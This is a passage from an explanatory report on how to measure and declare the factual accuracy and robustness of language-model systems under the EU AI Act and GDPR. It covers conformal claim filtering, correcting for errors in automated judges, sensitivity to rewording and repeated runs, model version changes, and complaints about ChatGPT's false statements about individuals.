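A provider can also use claim-level confidence to change the text before the user sees it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from marked examples. Their procedure is:

1. Let the model write an answer, and split it into claims.
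2. Give each claim a confidence score. The best method they tried generates five more answers and counts how many contain the claim.
3. Have people mark the claims in n example answers. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds. For a tolerated failure rate α, choose the one in place (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. In use, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold and merge the rest into a text.

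Suppose a summary has four true claims, with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 1, and one false claim about an invented master's degree, with a score of 2. Deleting the false claim requires a threshold above 2, which also deletes the true claim that scored 1.

With 49 marked summaries and a tolerated failure rate of 20%, the provider takes the 40th lowest threshold. A new summary has a threshold of its own, which nobody knows, and it is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it needs no more than the chosen threshold is therefore at least 40/50. In general, if there are no ties,

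1 − α ≤ P(the source supports every remaining claim) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This holds for any model and any confidence score, however bad, as long as the examples and the new cases are "exchangeable", meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one population are exchangeable. The assumption fails if a user calibrates on tidy CVs and then processes scanned ones, or replaces the model after calibration.

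The guarantee is also an average over all new cases and all the sets of examples that the provider might have drawn, so it need not hold for a particular applicant or group. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 examples per dataset into halves for calibration and testing, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, although some of that variation comes from the small test halves.

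When the confidence score is poor, the system has to delete more of the answer. With GPT-4, the share of biographies without an unsupported claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but the system had to delete about half of all claims. The share of correct answers rose by about 15 points both on real Google questions, where the system deleted a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics problems, where it deleted a tenth. An empty answer counts as correct, so a provider should always report the share of claims deleted alongside the guaranteed probability.

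Deleting claims can also change what a text conveys. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and wrote that it needed more information. The filtered version described only a blues guitarist, which was correct but no longer showed the reader that the name was ambiguous. In reasoning, deleting one step can remove the basis for the next. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem by extending the method to steps that depend on each other.

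### Correcting for the judge's errors

Nearly all these scores come from automated judges. A judge that makes errors can still give a usable measurement if the errors are known and can be corrected for.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let θ be the true share of right answers, a the share of right answers that the judge passes, and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so the expected pass rate p is

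p = θ × a + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ × (a + b − 1) + 1 − b, and therefore

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones, and passes 88% of all answers. Then

θ = (0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.75 = 0.907

About 91% of the answers are right, or roughly 907 out of 1,000. The judge passes 862 of those and 19 of the 93 wrong ones, which gives the observed pass rate of about 88%.

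The true figure is higher than the raw one, even though the judge accepts one wrong answer in five, because there are few wrong answers to accept and many right ones to reject. With these error rates, the raw figure is too low if true accuracy is above 80% and too high if it is below. For example, a system that is right half the time would get a pass rate of 57.5%. The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are, because it shrinks every difference in true accuracy by a quarter.

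To estimate a and b, people mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. When a system is accurate, the estimate of a matters more than the estimate of b. If a were 92% instead of 95%, the corrected figure would be 94%, and if it were 98%, the figure would be 87%. Changing b by 5 points either way moves the result by less than one point. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. If a and b add up to 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so no correction is possible.

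Some studies instead report the rates at which a judge's acceptances and rejections are correct, which do not fit into this formula. In a human audit of 300 claims, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. Such rates depend on how many of the claims are true. The judge in the example is correct on 98% of the answers it passes and 62% of those it rejects, but if it were checking a system that is right half the time, these figures would be 83% and 94%.

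The audit suggests that VeriScore is too strict. If the audit's rates held for all the biographies, the original model's 27.6 claims would include about 17 supported ones instead of 12. But the two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, so the human standard is uncertain too.

### How good the judges are

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 of which were properly grounded. These rates for the two judges they chose follow from the published figures:

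| | Passes grounded answers | Rejects ungrounded answers | Agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 49% | 76% |

A judge that passed every answer would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges, because people passed most of the answers. A cancer test that always comes back negative likewise has high statistical accuracy, because most people don't have cancer. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose judges by macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers. Both judges are still much weaker than the one in the worked example.

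On average, the two judges would pass about 42% of ungrounded answers. A model that never gave a grounded answer should therefore score about 42% before vague answers are disqualified, but o3 scored 36.2%. The disqualified answers may explain the difference, or the judges' error rates may vary from model to model. Either way, a provider can't correct its own score using only a judge's published error rates.

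### Judges favour their own family

Error rates vary partly because judges tend to prefer text from their own model. A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are better, a difficulty that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how the judge and a panel of other models rank the same answer to a medical question. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the bias seems to come mostly from the style or content of the text.

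The evidence on families of models is less clear. The medical study found a similar effect for the whole family, but its calculation included the judge's own answers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that also process images, the judge tended to favour its own family in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

The bias also varies by judge and subject. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. It adds that in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the same model strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones. According to the medical study, self-preference persists even when the marking criteria are fully objective, so a stricter checklist is unlikely to remove it.

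A judge that is more lenient toward its own model family can noticeably inflate the declared accuracy. Suppose it rejects 80% of wrong answers in general but only 65% of those from its own family. If the tested system belongs to that family, a pass rate of 88% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 88% (0.53 / 0.60), but a provider that used the general rejection rate would declare 91%. Using judges from several companies, as FACTS does, reduces the influence of any one of them. A provider should still measure a and b on answers from the system it sells.

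### True statements that mislead

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Li, Yi and Chen object to making accuracy the main remedy for hallucination. They develop the argument in a law journal article, *Accuracy paradox* (2026). They think regulators who rely on accuracy overlook other harms and may add to them, though they don't oppose making models more accurate.

Part of the objection is that accurate fragments can form a misleading whole. The example given is an invented academic reference with real authors, a real journal and a plausible title. This is perhaps not the best example, because a competent claim checker would also test whether those authors published that article in that journal, and find that they did not.

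Omissions are harder to catch. A summary might correctly state that an applicant left her last job after four months but leave out that she was covering for someone on parental leave. The summary's precision is 100%, but the recruiter may still conclude that she is unreliable.

Metrics can deal with some of this. If the list of required facts includes the reason for leaving, a summary that omits it will have lower recall. FACTS takes this approach in its test for questions about images, where an answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 60%, but did both in only 44%. A provider could also have one group of recruiters read the summaries and another read the full CVs, and count how often their decisions differ. That would detect misleading summaries even if nobody had listed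 the missing fact, but it would cost much more, and recruiters disagree even when they read the same material.

Li, Yi and Chen also argue that higher accuracy can create misplaced trust. People infer from a good average that the answer in front of them is right, and stop checking. Whether this does more harm than the extra accuracy prevents depends on how far checking falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error and recruiters carefully check 90% of them, so they miss 10 errors. If a better system makes 20 errors but recruiters check only 10% of its summaries, they miss 18. They would miss fewer errors with the better system than with the original if they checked more than half of its summaries.

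Testing the model alone can't show which of these will happen, because the checking rate depends on the users. A provider could measure that rate by planting known errors in summaries during a trial and counting how many the recruiters find. The provider could then report the number of errors that remain after human review, alongside the system's own accuracy.

Li, Yi and Chen also warn that accuracy tests measure agreement with the information that is easiest to find. Search-based checkers have this weakness. VeriScore, for example, gives a true claim with no evidence online the same mark as a false one. If an applicant trained at a small college with no website, the summariser would look less accurate for mentioning it. Checking the summary against her own documents avoids this problem, but no metric can determine which facts from those documents a fair summary has to mention.

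## Robustness: the same question repeated and reworded

A claim-level score measures a system's answers to one wording of each request, usually from a single run. Users phrase the same request in many ways, mistype it and sometimes ask twice, and the answer may change each time. Robustness is how well performance holds up under such variation.

Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently" (paragraph 1) and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies (paragraph 4). Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, which it treats as a cybersecurity matter. The Act does not define consistency, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses the dictionary meaning, stable or uniform performance.

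That still leaves two readings, and no court has yet had to choose between them. The narrow reading requires only the level of accuracy to stay the same, so a system that is right 90% of the time every month complies even if it answers the same question differently each day. The wide reading requires the same answer to the same question. The grammar of paragraph 1 favours the narrow reading, because it requires consistency in the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the word "inconsistencies" in paragraph 4 favours the wide one.

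*Regulating AI Agents* also criticises the Act for treating robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the main remedy. These measures don't help when a language model runs without technical faults but gets a reworded question wrong.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 15 says that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness has no useful meaning without that context. A provider first has to specify what must stay stable, which changes it must withstand, and in which setting. The use case, the data and the model then determine which changes are worth testing.

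One paper compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first tested a kidney cancer system on images that its developers had deliberately manipulated. The second trained a tuberculosis system on X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured the area under the ROC curve before and after the change, but neither test would have revealed much about the other system's likely problems.

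Exam scoring, one of the Act's high-risk uses, is an example of how the questions apply to language. A hypothetical system marks short history answers in Finnish schools and writes a one-sentence reason for each mark.

- **Of what?** The mark and the substance of the reason should stay the same. The wording of the reason can vary.
- **To what?** For text, Tamponi and colleagues distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences. Here these would be typing errors, synonyms and reworded answers. Some students will also write in Swedish, and the marking criteria may reach the model in a different order.
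- **Use case.** In a history exam, a typing error should not change the mark. In a spelling test it should.
- **Data.** Scanned handwriting produces different errors from typing, and the provider may have few Swedish answers to test with.
- **Model.** A program that counts keywords gives the same result whatever the order of the criteria. A language model may not.

How large a drop is acceptable also depends on the setting, since a two-point drop matters more in a final exam than in weekly homework.

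Tamponi and colleagues want layered standards. A general standard would set the principles and terms, and standards for each domain would list the relevant changes and how to test for them. A public repository of methods that providers could contribute to would keep the advice current. They point out that the Commission, in its standardisation request, already asks for at least a range of technical options where a standard can't cover every purpose.

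This would make it harder for a provider to test only the changes its system handles well. But the general standards are already late, and domain standards would take longer still. Providers may also be reluctant to publish their failures in a repository. It is not yet clear how much of this will be covered by the planned European robustness standard, prEN 18229-5.

### The average fall and the worst case

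Once the provider has chosen the changes, the simplest measure is the fall in accuracy under each one. Say that an output of the exam marker counts as right if teachers accept both the mark and the reason. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the test | Accuracy | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 90% | – |
| Reworded answers | 89% | 1 |
| Answers with typing errors | 85% | 5 |
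| Answers in Swedish | 80% | 10 |
| Marking criteria reordered | 88% | 2 |

The average fall of 4.5 points would reassure a buyer who has no Swedish-speaking students, but it would mislead a buyer who has many, for whom the worst case, 80%, is more informative. A provider can easily publish the whole table.

"Worst case" can also mean the share of answers that the system marks correctly in all five versions. The provider cannot calculate this share from the table and has to compare the results answer by answer. It could be as high as 80%, if all the errors in the other versions fall on answers that the system also marks incorrectly in Swedish, or as low as 32%, if no two versions share an error.

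### Right every time

The same problem arises when identical input is run repeatedly. Suppose three systems each average 90% accuracy. The first always fails on the same tenth of the questions. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any question. The third always gets the same 80% of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| | Fixed errors | Random errors | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
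| Accuracy per run | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right five times out of five | 90% | 59% | 81% |
| Right at least once in five | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Right by majority of five | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The 59% figure (0.9⁵) applies if the runs are independent. With ten runs it would be 35%, so the declaration has to include the number of runs.

The last row gives outcome consistency, using a formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If a system succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system that is always wrong therefore scores 1, so outcome consistency means little without the accuracy. The table gives the values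 for a very large number of runs. Five runs would give about 0.71 and 0.84 for the last two systems, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

All three systems are equally good for a user who asks one question once, but their errors have different consequences. If errors are random, two students who hand in identical answers may get different marks. Fixed errors give both students the same mark, but the system always marks the same kind of answer too low. The provider can at least find fixed errors in testing and warn customers about them.

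The table also shows when redundancy, the remedy that Article 15 suggests, works for a language model. Taking the majority answer from five runs removes nearly all the random errors but does not reduce the errors of the other two systems.

A model's outcomes can vary between runs even with the temperature set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing words. Rabanser and colleagues observed this and point to causes such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the maker's servers. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks that involve several steps and tools. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

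### How much does rewording matter?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions and let them answer freely. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results for single questions were much less stable. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right in the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. Its result depended on the wording for 15% of the problems, so it solved at most 85% of them in every wording.

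Taking the majority answer across all wordings brought GPT-4.1's mathematics score back to 93.6%. On two sets of factual questions, it raised the average score by only one point or slightly more.

In the study, up to 47% of questions got conflicting results, but on the factual questions the researchers count "wrong" and "not attempted" as different results. One small Qwen model had a conflict rate of 47% on a set where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so nearly all those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

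Faulty paraphrases are another possible source of error. Human annotators agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that a pair of questions asked exactly the same thing. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. These errors would barely affect average accuracy but could noticeably lower the share of questions answered correctly in every version. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

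Typing errors may reduce accuracy more than rewording does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy within each group, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
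|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paraphrases came from another language model, GPT-4o, which may have tidied up the questions and made them easier. A provider would do better to collect different wordings of the same request from real users. Writing out the reasoning first made Claude more accurate but barely more robust. Its average drop in accuracy under three word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

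Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in results comes from wording and how much from some questions simply being harder. Let p be the share of versions in which a model gets a given question right, and P its accuracy over everything. Then

brittleness = average of p(1 − p) / [P(1 − P)]

If the five runs in the earlier table were five wordings, the system with fixed errors would have a brittleness of 0, the one with random errors would have 1, and the mixed system would have 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. Most of the open models in the study scored roughly half, and the two commercial ones scored above a quarter. These figures are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some of the variation may be run-to-run noise. Because brittleness is a share rather than an amount, a system with very few errors can have a high score if those few depend on wording.

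Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. With a traditional method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an automated judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

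This is a good reason to check the marking before blaming the model. But the same study supports the point about single questions. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on a set of very hard science questions. A model that marks exams could have a perfectly steady average and still treat many students differently depending on how its developers phrased the prompt.

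### Humanity's First Exam

The newest large test combines repetition and rewording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions in November 2026. The questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. They come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants, which may have different answers.

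Each model answered every question six times. From these runs, the researchers estimate the chance that four runs of a question would all be right. For a question with c right answers out of six, this is the number of ways to pick four right runs divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 0.33 (5/15) if five are, and 0.07 (1/15) if four are. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 runs, four per question, would all be right. One wrong answer in 24 runs therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to 0.33.

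The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered 86% correctly in all 16 runs. For comparison, the last column below gives the rate calculated from the single-try figure, assuming that every run has the same independent chance of error.

| | Single try | All 16 runs right | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
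| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All the models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. The models most resemble the mixed system in the earlier example. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. When the better models failed a family of four questions, they usually missed only one, which suggests that they had the necessary skill but did not apply it every time.

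The 86% does not estimate accuracy in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter little for a system that only handles text. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

The settings also make a large difference. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% with high reasoning effort and 63.1% with low effort, which a provider might choose to save money. Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. People got 90.8% of the original questions right at the first attempt, without tools. Nobody asked them the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

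A provider could use the same design with its own material. To test the exam marker, it might take 200 student answers, write three variants of each, and run the originals and variants four times each. That is 3,200 runs, and teachers would have to agree on the right mark for each version.

### When the maker changes the model

Each of these figures describes one version of a model, and a new version can score very differently. The score for all 16 runs rose from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with 5.2. Updates can also lower scores, as GPT-5.1's result on FACTS Grounding showed.

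A provider may not get to choose when the model in its product changes. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions in the summer of 2026, but could not include it in the results because, by the time they ran the tests, Google had retired it and was sending its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Any product that still relied on the old model would have been running on the new one, while its declared accuracy would have been measured on the old one.

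The usual protection is version pinning, in which the provider's software requests one dated version of a model instead of the latest. Romanou and colleagues, for example, tested the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. Pinning works only as long as the maker keeps that version running. A provider can keep an open model indefinitely because it has the files, but the model will slowly fall behind the state of the art that Recital 74 refers to. For a closed model, the written agreement that Article 25 requires is the obvious place to set a notice period and guarantee access to both versions during the changeover.

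During that time, the provider can run a regression test, which puts the same questions to the old and new versions. If the old version gets 450 of 500 right and the new one 460, the gain of 10 may consist of 30 questions that are newly right and 20 that are newly wrong. In that case, the gain could easily be due to chance (the two-sided p-value is about 0.2), and some of the 20 new errors may be serious.

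Inconsistency makes such a test harder to interpret. If the mixed system from the earlier example answered the same 500 questions twice, about 25 answers would change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, even without an update. The provider should therefore run the old version at least twice to find out how much change is normal. It also needs to run each question with a newly wrong answer several times before it can call the error a regression.

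Between updates, the provider has to monitor the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists three kinds of check for Article 15: stress-testing the system with extreme loads or unusual cases, detecting changes in the incoming data, and deliberately introducing faults under controlled conditions. For the exam marker, a change in the data might be a new history syllabus or a switch from typed to scanned answers. Spain's AESIA has a separate guide to robustness, which also covers monitoring and backup plans.

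The provider could also have the system mark a small sample of live answers twice and record how often the marks agree. This needs no teacher, so it can run every day. A sudden drop in agreement would suggest something had changed, but steady agreement would not prove the marks were right.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for Article 15 that covers the limits of such checks, including their frequency, and what those limits mean for accuracy. The number of questions also limits what a check can detect. A monthly test of 200 questions on a system that is 90% accurate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. It would very probably reveal a fall to 80%, but it could easily miss a fall to 88%.

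## Accuracy of statements about people under data protection law

If a chatbot writes something false about a person, that person can turn to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the chatbot's overall error rate is low. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It predates the AI Act and applies to chatbots whether or not that Act classes them as high-risk.

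The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes of the processing. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have data erased in certain cases.

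Article 15 of the AI Act concerns a level of accuracy that a provider measures over many outputs, whereas the GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to each statement about a person. If a model gives the wrong date of birth for someone, that person doesn't have to prove that such errors are common, and the date is still inaccurate even if the model is accurate on average.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

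Two complaints by noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings data protection cases, test how these rules apply to ChatGPT. It filed the first with the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of replying that it lacked the information.

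According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. It could block data on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also failed to disclose what data it held on him or where the data came from. noyb asked the authority to investigate OpenAI's accuracy measures, order it to answer his access request, bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

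The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much more harmful statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but he does have three sons, and the answer included his real home town.

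He contacted OpenAI and got what noyb calls a "template-answer". The complaint asks the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data and suggests a fine.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since improved accuracy. The complaint concedes that search may make the story less likely to reappear. Browsing reduced errors in OpenAI's biography test of GPT-5, but that test used people with Wikipedia articles. A search for a private citizen may find nothing, in which case it helps only if the model then declines to answer.

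Both cases are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI has an establishment in Dublin, and the GDPR generally assigns cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment. noyb had argued that the Dublin office mostly did sales and that decisions about the model were made in the United States, so Norway could act alone. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024) still listed the birthday case as pending in December 2025. The Norwegian case was pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, and the last entry in its log (noyb, 2025) dates from June 2025.

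The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) gives some idea of what OpenAI can do for a complainant. It describes a settled complaint from the Netherlands about access to data. OpenAI explained that its training data is not indexed by person, and that searching for a specific identifier, such as an email address, will not find every mention of someone. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant asked for the data in June 2023 and got a copy in October 2024.

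Such a filter would probably do little for Hjalmar Holmen. The murder story was an invention, so there may be no false document in the training data to remove.

### No ruling on accuracy yet

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final European enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The paper's summary of the findings covers the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, but not accuracy.

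In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision after OpenAI appealed. According to PPC Land (2026), the published reasons concern only jurisdiction, and the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The case therefore gives no guidance on false statements.

Regulators have had some effect without a lasting fine. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, but none of these corrects a false statement. Accuracy also does not seem to be a priority for Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Its report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on accuracy.

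The law on this point looks fairly stable. The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR, but it would not change the accuracy principle or the right to rectification.

### Does the model contain the false statement?

OpenAI can delete a stored conversation. Whether a person can also demand a change to the model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and regulators disagree about that.

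The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models don't store personal data. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and during training the model learns which fragments tend to follow which others. In the Commissioner's view, these are linguistic patterns, not information about any particular Mia Müller. Researchers have made models reproduce personal details from their training data, but the Commissioner replies that such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, such means of identification don't make information personal data.

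The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a different line in December 2024. As the BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) summarises it, models trained on personal data may contain some of it. (The BfDI is Germany's federal data protection commissioner.)

The dispute matters most for the remedy. If the Board is right, the rights to correction and erasure could apply to the model itself, which would give Hjalmar Holmen's demand for fine-tuning a possible legal basis. On the Hamburg view, these rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs, so a reliable output filter might be enough.

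Hamburg still holds chatbot operators responsible. In its example, a person types their name into the chatbot of a company or public authority and gets wrong information. The person can demand a correction from that organisation, even if it licensed the model from someone else. An employer that uses an AI recruitment assistant would be in the same position. It can correct a false summary in an applicant's file, but it may be unable to stop the model from writing the same thing again.

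In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen first asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen's answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A murder report with a real name, town and family would presumably count as factual.

### Can purpose or a disclaimer excuse an error?

UK law has kept the same accuracy principle, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has made the most detailed case for judging outputs by their purpose. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence* (April 2024) distinguishes "accuracy", which concerns whether personal data is correct and up to date, from the "statistical accuracy" of a system.

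By the ICO's reasoning, a tool that suggests plots for video games does not necessarily need accurate outputs, even if it attaches invented facts to real people. A tool that summarises customer complaints needs both statistical accuracy and accuracy under data protection law. If a customer's file wrongly records a missed payment, a faithful summary of the file is statistically accurate but repeats the error about the customer.

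The ICO's position had barely changed when it reported on the consultation in *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*. Respondents broadly agreed that purpose matters but disagreed about who is responsible. Developers said responsibility lies with deployers and users, who choose the purpose. A respondent from the financial sector said that developers remain primarily accountable for the quality of the output. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, supported judging accuracy by use and asked the regulator to drop requirements that are not technically feasible.

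noyb accepts errors in homework but not in information about people. If a system cannot produce accurate results, its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argues, nobody may use it to generate data about individuals. OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate, but noyb treats the warning as an admission that the model cannot comply. The case against disclaimers, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is that a company can't spread false information and then add a small note that all of it may be untrue.

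The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce came close to this position in its preliminary report of May 2024. It found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, "including information relating to individuals" (quoted in Hummel, 2024, *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*). The taskforce wanted OpenAI to warn users that text may be biased or made up, but added that such measures "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in ITPro, *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*).

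The two sides disagree less than they appear to about a question such as "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The ICO also wants accuracy to be central when people rely on a model for information rather than inspiration, and this user plainly wanted information. The argument that the accuracy required depends on the model's purpose is strongest for fiction. It is much weaker if a company can call its chatbot a creative tool while millions of people use it to look things up.

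Another weakness of disclaimers is that they warn only the reader of an answer. If a neighbour or an employer asks about someone, the warning may make them more careful, but the person they asked about may never learn that the answer exists. A law firm also told the ICO that developers may put less effort into accuracy if disclaimers are enough to comply.

Taken literally, noyb's standard would probably require today's chatbots to refuse most questions about people, including politicians. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step", so a disclaimer alone is not enough, but accuracy need not be guaranteed. No European court has yet decided which steps are reasonable for a language model.

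### One false answer in 10,000

A chatbot whose answers about people are 99.99% accurate still makes false statements in 100 of every million answers. Each of those answers could give someone grounds for a complaint, even though the accuracy figure would look very good in a declaration under the AI Act.

The rate also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose the million answers are about 1,000 people, with 1,000 answers each. An error rate of 0.01% could mean that 100 people each have one false answer and 999 correct ones. It could also mean that all 100 errors concern one man with the same name as a criminal, so that a tenth of the answers about him are false.

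Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 answers with no errors. Counting errors also ignores their severity, since a false claim of murder counts the same as a wrong birthday.

A low error rate is still worth having, because halving it halves the number of false answers. A low rate could also help a company argue that it took reasonable steps before anyone complained, but it can't settle the complaint.

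### What a company could measure instead

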